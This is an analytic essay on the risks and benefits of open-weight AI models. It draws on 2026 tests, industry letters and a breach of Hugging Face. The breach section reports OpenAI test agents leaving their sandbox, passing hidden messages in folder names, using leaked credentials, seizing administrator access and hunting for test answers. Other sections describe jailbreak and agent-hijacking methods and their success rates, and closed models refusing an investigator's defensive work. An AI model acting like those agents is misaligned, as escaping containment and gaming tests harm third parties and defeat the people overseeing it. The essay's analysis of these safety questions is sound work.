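The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the danger as already present. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, including strong hacking ability, creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame the refusals by trying again a few times. AISI doesn't call for a ban, and it lists benefits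 of open models, among them private hosting and safety research that requires access to the weights, including some of its own.

Anthropic's position is more qualified than its critics suggest. Amodei published the July statement after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He accepts that open models "potentially" present a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks, for much the same reasons as Seger and colleagues. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

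Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would work only if they were global and included China. The tests should show whether open models add risk. Amodei is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. Openness is irrelevant to that fear, since a state might train the most dangerous model in secret.

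The same test can still affect open and closed models differently. A closed model might pass because of the filters and monitoring around it, while an open one has to pass on its weights alone. A testing rule could therefore keep the most capable open models unpublished without explicitly banning them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls Anthropic's support for models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic staff soon thought that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had such abilities. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit from it.

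OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* on 17 August 2026 that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman didn't name the model but linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* (2026). OpenAI had begun offering its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders earlier that year, and Brockman saw open models eroding the head start this gave those defenders.

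The warning came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference described the break-in as a sign of what attackers would soon do with powerful open models. The incident is good evidence that AI can carry out real attacks, but it does little to show that openness is to blame, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed.

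Brockman asks organisations to quickly start using AI to find and fix security weaknesses, and thinks this could make the internet more secure than it has ever been. ChatGPT took about 15 minutes to find 13 weaknesses in Brockman's personal website and about an hour to fix them. Brockman doesn't ask anyone to stop publishing weights, and recommends several OpenAI products while noting that competitors sell alternatives.

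### Waiting for the first harm

Alexander thinks that open weights "probably won't be long-term sustainable" but doesn't want to ban them now. Alexander argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but accept drastic measures once one has begun, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since campaigners have limited influence, on this view they should demand early action only against dangers for which the first warning would come too late.

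Alexander puts an AI takeover in that category. A superintelligent system that planned to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, and the research needed to prevent this could take years. People would notice criminal misuse sooner. If criminals used open models to hack people on a large scale, they might do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

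Alexander expects the same of biological attacks. The non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists killed a median of zero people, and AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. At first, an anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one, and Alexander thinks that would be enough to bring a ban.

Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so nobody may attempt one between the two stages. If attempts come at random, on average once every two years, and AI takes a year to pass from the first stage to the second, there is about a 61% chance that nobody tries in that year and no warning comes. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. At two a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the plan depends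 on the frequency of attempts, which is unknown.

The irreversibility argument also counts against the plan. A ban after the first deaths would stop later releases but leave earlier copies in use, so it works only if the models already public can't do much worse. Alexander thinks that people today can use an open model but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could, which would limit the danger. Still, fine-tuning can add particular harmful skills. *Beyond the Binary* takes the opposite position and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

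Alexander worries less about an open model trying to take over, because closed models are about six months ahead. If their developers had learned to make them safe, people would have six months to prepare, with help from stronger AI.

### The commercial interest

Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that these companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect large firms from competitors. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every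 three to five months.

Open-weight models do put pressure on prices. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips people use to run open models.

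Amodei denies wanting protection from competition and points out that a ban on business use, which Anthropic opposes, would have provided it. That is a fair answer to the crudest form of the charge, but costly testing rules could also favour rich companies. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's evidence, but it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. AISI and Seger and colleagues, who don't sell AI models, reach much the same conclusion about dangerous models.

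### When an equal model is already free

Defenders of marginal risk point out that withholding one model does little good if criminals can download an equally capable one. Tom Uren, writing for Lawfare in June 2026, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He expects everyone to one day have a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos on a desktop computer, and wants governments to concentrate on securing the systems such models could attack.

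Anthropic used similar reasoning after the US government placed export controls on two of its models in June 2026. The company objected that the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web notes that the same argument appeared a month later in the open letter, this time in defense of open weights. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can screen requests and ban users. A criminal gains more from a copy of a model that nobody can switch off than from an account that the company can close, so this defense of open weights holds only if an equally capable rival model is also open.

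The reply is hard to rebut where such a rival exists, but it can't justify the first release of a given ability. Tse and colleagues also warn that comparing models on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, since better reasoning can make a model more useful to someone who has got past its safeguards.

### What an attacker needs besides a model

Severe misuse also requires more than a model. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the disease, and most classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale, as Alexander points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, though it still lists highly motivated attackers as a concern.

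Computing power is less of an obstacle. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could run it for 0.2 to 6 cents per 750-word request. Today's largest open models need more hardware, but an attacker can rent it and may need only one answer that reveals a critical flaw.

The reply is most convincing for models that only give advice. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), describes a criminal economy with its own brokers of stolen access, payment systems and weapons markets. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of this economy, which suggests that a model able to help with only one would change little. Saxe worries that criminals running an open model in private could set teams of AI agents to work on many tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it.

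Some advocates of openness have become less sure about cyberattacks. In April 2026 Nathan Lambert, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, called the prospect of an open model as capable as Mythos "more nuanced" than earlier scares, which concerned more hypothetical dangers. By late October, after a run of critical software flaws nicknamed "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Lambert also thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", since more people were busy patching. The flaws show that AI has made computer security riskier, but not how much open weights contributed, because closed models can find flaws too.

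## The view that openness lowers overall risk

Most people who think openness makes AI safer accept that a published model is easier to misuse than the same model behind an interface. But they argue that keeping models closed creates larger dangers, because outsiders can't find a closed model's flaws, victims of an attack may be refused help, and a few companies end up controlling a technology that everyone needs. This is a claim about total risk, so it could be true even if open models made some crimes more common.

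### The industry letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. The US government was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, and the signatories urged it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir. Google, OpenAI and Amazon signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

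The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also be misused or stolen, and can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They argue that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They add that open weights widen access, increase competition and let customers keep control of their own data.

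Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and that the world needs both open and closed models at the leading edge. Huang has since left Nvidia, which could weaken support for open models, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

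Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed the claims about security, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's position often follows from how it makes money. The signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips; Hugging Face, which depends on people sharing models; and Together AI and Fireworks AI, which charge customers for running them. Closed developers also have a lot of revenue to lose, since Tech Policy Press cites Mozilla's finding that open models do a third of the work but earn only 4% of the revenue.

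OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by self-interest. But signing a letter requires little of a company. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools. Neither OpenAI nor Google was a founding member, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*.

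### Inspection by outsiders

Anyone with a model's weights can test it without asking the developer, and can repeat the test on the same version. AI Frontiers argues that auditors and regulators could use this access to find hidden faults before people rely on a model. For example, they could check whether it repeats foreign propaganda or inserts backdoors into the software it writes. Outsiders can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and the developer may change it afterwards.

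The Stimson Center, a foreign policy research institute, adds in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that closed development leaves a single company responsible for finding problems. That company may or may not be better at this, it says, than a large and varied community.

More testing is a benefit of openness, but it lowers risk only if someone can fix what the testers find. Publishing a test result can also show criminals which model to use.

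### The comparison with open source software

The signatories of the July letter compare open weights with open source software, which now supports most of the internet. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, the open source operating system that runs most web servers, they can point to the faulty lines of code. A programmer rewrites those lines, others check the change, and Linux users install the new version.

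The method works on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Linux project disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026. AI tools probably found them, though this is unconfirmed. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving selected security teams access to closed models for this kind of work. Closed models may therefore have helped find the flaws, so the example is better evidence for publishing code than for publishing weights.

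Linux users can ignore updates too, but they usually have good reason to install them, because a flaw puts their own computers at risk. The same is true of some faults in AI models. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses will want the corrected version, but a fraudster whose model writes convincing fake bank emails will keep the old one. Openness can therefore reduce the risk to deployers, as it does with ordinary software, without reducing the risk to third parties.

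The comparison also applies to the programs around a model, because they are ordinary code. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes NOOA, an open source framework from Nvidia that is meant to make AI agents easier to test and audit. Programmers can fix a flaw in NOOA the same way they fix one in Linux.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. An agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a task on its own. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

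The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment designed to keep them off the internet. They got out through Artifactory, an internal service they could still use to fetch software.

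OpenAI had some warning. In May, agents in training began using Artifactory to leave notes asking one another for missing files, and some exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents misusing Artifactory during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. By 4 July, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and used it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

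The break-in followed within days:

- **8 July:** Agents began exchanging messages again, this time by writing them into the names of folders.
- **9 July:** An agent exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet.
- **10 July:** An agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.
- **11 July:** An agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal their own files. Agents then found a way to run commands on the servers.
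- **12 July:** Less than 13 hours after first running code there, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.
- **13 July:** An agent modified a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

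Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible, and it announced their role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### When closed models refuse to help

Hugging Face's staff used AI to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading closed models. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026).

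The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers' data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company's systems.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng presents the case as a clear example of open models making people safer. A closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open model had helped. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts. But he thinks safety depends more on whether people use a tool responsibly than on how it is made, and he compares AI to a hammer. He also thinks openness "casts sunlight" on technology, and he accuses some safety campaigners of stoking fear to win rules that protect large companies from competition.

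Ng is right that closed developers can cause serious accidents. OpenAI kept the research model's weights secret, but this did not protect Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that basic measures such as a stronger sandbox and human monitoring would have prevented the breach. He also said that several other organisations had had similar incidents. The case also shows that a model's refusals can hinder defenders when they most need help.

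The breach doesn't show that published weights are safe. GLM-5.2 helped to analyse the attack, but a separate AI-assisted monitoring system had already detected it. The attacking models were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and anyone can run an open model without safeguards. Uren expects open models to reach this level of hacking ability before long, and thinks the breach shows what their misuse will look like. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If that is right, releasing the same models' weights would have been more dangerous than offering the models through those products.

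The hammer comparison also leaves out what happens when a user is irresponsible. A company that hosts its model can close that person's account, but it can't take back a model the person has downloaded.

Closed developers can help defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models for defensive work. This should reduce refusals during an attack, but only for companies that joined beforehand, and their staff would still have to send sensitive data to OpenAI. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

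One breach isn't enough evidence to tell whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Saxe thinks AI in general has favoured defenders so far, because they have fixed tens of thousands of flaws while attackers still rely mostly on tricking people and exploiting known bugs. But Saxe was arguing for a faster release of the closed models Mythos and GPT-5.6, which defenders can use without anyone publishing the weights. Saxe also expects national militaries to eventually train open models such as GLM-5.3 for their own attacks.

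### Control for users

People who run a model themselves don't have to rely on a provider's promises of privacy, which AI Frontiers calls "parchment guarantees".

Users can also adapt an open model to their own work, which may make it more reliable for that work. If a general model misunderstood the abbreviations in a clinic's records, for example, the clinic might be able to reduce these mistakes by training it on examples. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The Stimson Center says that people outside the West can cheaply adapt open models to local needs.

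These are good reasons for a careful organisation to choose an open model. They are weaker evidence that openness lowers total risk, because the same control lets a criminal remove the safeguards.

### Power in a few hands

Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper that warned against publishing the most capable models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Seger was at the Tony Blair Institute by October 2026 and told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The two positions are compatible, since a model can be too dangerous to publish even if keeping it closed has a serious downside.

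That drawback arises because whoever controls a widely used model can decide who uses it and which questions it answers. The Stimson Center gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a request touched on a risky subject, an older and weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic told users about the switch unless the request seemed to concern distillation (training one model on another's answers). Researchers objected that the undisclosed switch misled users and held back open source research. Anthropic apologised and made it visible within two days.

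Governments can also put pressure on a small number of companies. The US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June came after a public dispute over the military use of its Claude models. The Stimson Center argues that safety rules could be used to punish companies that displease the government, though it doesn't claim that the dispute caused the controls. It accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, but for the longer term it would rather governments strengthen computer systems against attack. It criticises a proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

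AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies need AI for everything they do and have to rent it from a few companies. Open models would give them an alternative, and the competition could also improve closed services.

However, publishing weights spreads the ability to use a model more than the ability to make one. AI Frontiers admits that if progress depends mainly on computing power, only a few rich companies will be able to build the best models, and they may stop publishing them. Users of open models also need chips, which come from a few suppliers.

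Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). An American or European company that adopts one may therefore depend on a Chinese developer for future versions, but nobody can take away the version it already has. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

### Weighing concentration against misuse

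Researchers have no agreed way to measure the danger of misuse or of concentrated power. They can try to count the victims of misuse, though they may not know which model a criminal used. Concentration of power is harder to measure. Economists can calculate a company's market share, but not the chance that it will gain lasting control over how people live.

Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model would cause 50 extra deaths through misuse but reduce the chance that a few companies gain lasting control by 0.1 percentage points. Publishing would be worthwhile if such control were worse than 50,000 deaths, because 50 divided by 0.001 is 50,000. Even people who agreed on the starting figures could disagree about how many deaths are as bad as a loss of political freedom.

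The AI Frontiers essay on precaution responds to this uncertainty by arguing that a government should have confident evidence before it restricts a model. It says an estimate of risk should reflect how sure people are of it, as well as how likely and how severe the harm is. But if a government should give little weight to uncertain predictions of catastrophic misuse, it should also give little weight to uncertain predictions of corporate domination, such as "digital feudalism."

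The essay's evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 it said that even the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages". Mythos and the Hugging Face breach have since made that claim much harder to defend for cyberattacks. One of its practical suggestions has lasted better: governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before a release and a written explanation of the decision to publish. This would help with the lack of commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish an advanced model, a gap that *Beyond the Binary* identifies.

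The effects of a particular release are easier to compare. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or just determines who can use it easily. If an equally capable model is already public, publishing another adds little misuse but also little competition. The hardest case is the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because it does the most both to end a few companies' exclusive control of that ability and to help criminals.

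The conflict is smaller for models without dangerous abilities. A good open model for translation or bookkeeping can free small businesses from depending on a closed supplier without helping anyone make a weapon. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they can, they could publish much more capable models without giving criminals those abilities.

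## Whether the safeguards of closed models hold better

The argument that open weights are riskier depends on the safeguards of closed models holding clearly better than those of open ones. Openness could still lower overall risk if they do, but the wider the gap, the larger the benefits of openness would have to be.

### The American government's tests of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, made a detailed comparison in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the open-weight model that Z.ai released two months before announcing GLM-5.3. Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse to do. Others involved agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for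 the attacker instead of its user.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking questions | Asked 30 questions with a clearly harmful purpose, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Writing attack code | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 steps each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Measured how often the model answered and in how much detail | Answered more often and more fully than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
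| Hijacking with public attacks | Chose the best of 31 attacks for each malicious task and hiding place | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Used an automated system to search for attacks that worked on each model | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |

The two hacking results differ because of how CAISI framed the requests. GLM-5.2 refused when a question stated a malicious purpose, but helped when asked only to write code that exploits a flaw. Security professionals also write such code, and a criminal has no reason to mention a criminal purpose. The refusals would therefore stop careless users more often than skilled ones.

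The biology result is clearer evidence of a gap, but CAISI scored the answers for detail, not accuracy. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a successful jailbreak doesn't always get an attacker anything useful.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloads the weights might. The test fairly compares what each release gives a criminal, but it doesn't show that Z.ai is worse at safety training, because only the American models had added filters. CAISI says that tests of Z.ai's own service might have given different results. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them, so it treats its figures as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

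Hijacking is different because the user is the victim. A company whose agent reads customers' emails wants the agent to resist hidden instructions, so it has no reason to remove that protection after downloading the weights. Deployers can therefore learn something useful from GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking, even though the public can learn little from its refusals about what a criminal could do.

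### SaferAI's and Anthropic's tests

The safety non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The GLM-5.2 result fits CAISI's finding that the model never refused to write attack code, but seems to conflict with its finding that the model refused most openly malicious questions. Differences between the requests probably explain much of the apparent conflict.

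In tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that Anthropic published in September 2026, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. These results contrast with the view of a Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, who saw Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

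Anthropic sells a rival to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result. The test may also favour Claude if the testers chose techniques because they worked on GLM-5.3, since someone attacking Claude would choose ones that work on Claude. Even so, a failure rate of at least 64% against simple attacks is high regardless of how Claude performed. SaferAI and CAISI don't sell models, and their tests of GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion, though CAISI's results are more mixed.

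### How closed safeguards fail

The safeguards of closed models vary widely. In July 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading closed models under identical conditions. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one that reliably got help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* says that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks, for less than $300 each.

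FAR.AI used about 1,500 attacks, built mostly from publicly known techniques. Its Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest they could run, because it left out attackers who adapt after each refusal. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show that these models resist attackers who rely on known methods, but don't show that they would resist a well-funded team.

Expert teams have had more success at bypassing safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of work with most of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The team found a universal jailbreak for every leading model it tested, though improved safeguards had made this much harder. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested seven models, all closed except Qwen3-VL, and found that safety rates under attack fell below 6% in the worst case.

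Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model seems to resist some attacks even when they are repeated many times. A developer that monitors its service may notice a customer making dozens of suspicious requests and close the account, but no one monitors requests to a model that attackers run on their own computers.

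Some closed models can also be fine-tuned by customers on the developer's servers. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless training examples can weaken an open model's refusals, and there is no obvious reason why closed models would be different. But a closed developer can inspect the examples, reject a suspicious set and keep its filters running around the altered model. A developer that skips these checks loses much of the advantage of keeping its model closed.

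### Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

Even Fable 5, which did well in FAR.AI's test, has failed. BestHub's *How a Chinese Team Bypassed Fable 5’s Safety Classifier* says that university researchers from several countries got past the model's main filter on the day it launched. BestHub is a minor technology site, so its account deserves some caution, but it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result. A new technique can get past a filter that blocks known ones, and Anthropic may have changed the filter between the bypass and the test.

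The filter is a set of classifiers, AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous requests. In a post after it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block;
- high-risk uses that are also part of security professionals' ordinary work, such as breaking into a system to test it, which they should block until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts;
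- low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, many of which they should allow;
- harmless uses, such as fixing known flaws or investigating an attack, which they should allow.

Anthropic can't perfectly separate attackers from defenders, so its classifiers also block some safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem in July, although Anthropic counts investigating an attack as harmless.

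The same post proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), on which each level is several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find it.

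If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, it scores 0 overall, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been dangerous, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This applies marginal risk to safeguards, and it has the same problem with a moving baseline. Suppose Fable 5 can find a type of flaw that no other available model can. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability would be severe, but its score would fall if someone published an open model with the same ability, even though Fable 5 was no better protected. The lower score would correctly show that the jailbreak mattered less, but it would not show that the open model had given criminals an easier way to attack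 people.

The scale is an early draft by a company grading failures of its own product. But unlike a simple failure rate, it distinguishes a jailbreak that produces a rude answer from one that helps an expert break into a power station.

### What a developer can do after a failure

The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard after someone breaks it. Anthropic, for instance, invites security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a site for disclosing security flaws. Once a developer reproduces a jailbreak, it can change the filters on its own servers, and the change applies to every later request. It can also search its records for people who used the jailbreak and close their accounts. If no quick repair works, it can take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 under the June export controls.

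The developer of an open-weight model can fix its own service the same way, but it can't fix the copies people have downloaded. Under Anthropic's scale, a reviewer can rate a jailbreak as more severe if nobody can fix it soon, which would be the case for every failure in an open model's published weights.

Potential victims then have to protect themselves. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open models help them, because a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, according to The Next Web, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which can't easily replace old equipment, though a large technology company could respond much faster.

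Closed developers don't always use their power to respond. FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to persuade people to support extreme acts, including crimes. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that this test and its work on GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. But its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. Developers also can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak is unlikely to report it.

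### Openness or the developer

The open models in these comparisons were all Chinese, and the closed models that did best came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The results could therefore reflect differences between companies or countries as well as the effect of openness.

The rules for AI models differ. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. A voluntary White House scheme reviews the hacking risks of certain closed models but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. However, Chinese researchers do study severe risks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, assessed AI models for dangers including hacking and manipulation.

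An older set of scores helps separate the effect of openness from the effect of the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results from five safety tests run by Stanford, scored from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's average and its score on HarmBench, the test where the models differed most.

| Model | Release | Average | HarmBench |
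|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Closed | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open weights | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | Open weights | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | Closed | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Meta's open model did as well as Google's closed one, and DeepSeek's open model did better than xAI's closed one. On HarmBench, the closed models average 0.74 and the two open ones 0.57, a gap of 0.17, but the best and worst closed models differ by 0.58. The averages mean little with only two open models, but the developer clearly matters a great deal, and a customer can't assume that a model is well protected just because it is closed.

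According to Davies's talk, resistance to jailbreaks depended on how much a developer had invested in safeguards and had little to do with how capable the model was. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so this result gives no reason to expect a developer's safeguards to improve simply because its models become more capable.

Openness may itself affect how much a developer invests in safeguards. A company that plans to publish a model has less reason to build expensive filters, since users can switch them off. If so, some of the difference between developers is an indirect effect of openness, and a comparison that controlled for investment would understate the effect of openness.

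The scores also don't measure what happens after the models are released, when anyone can train the refusals out of Llama 4 but not out of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

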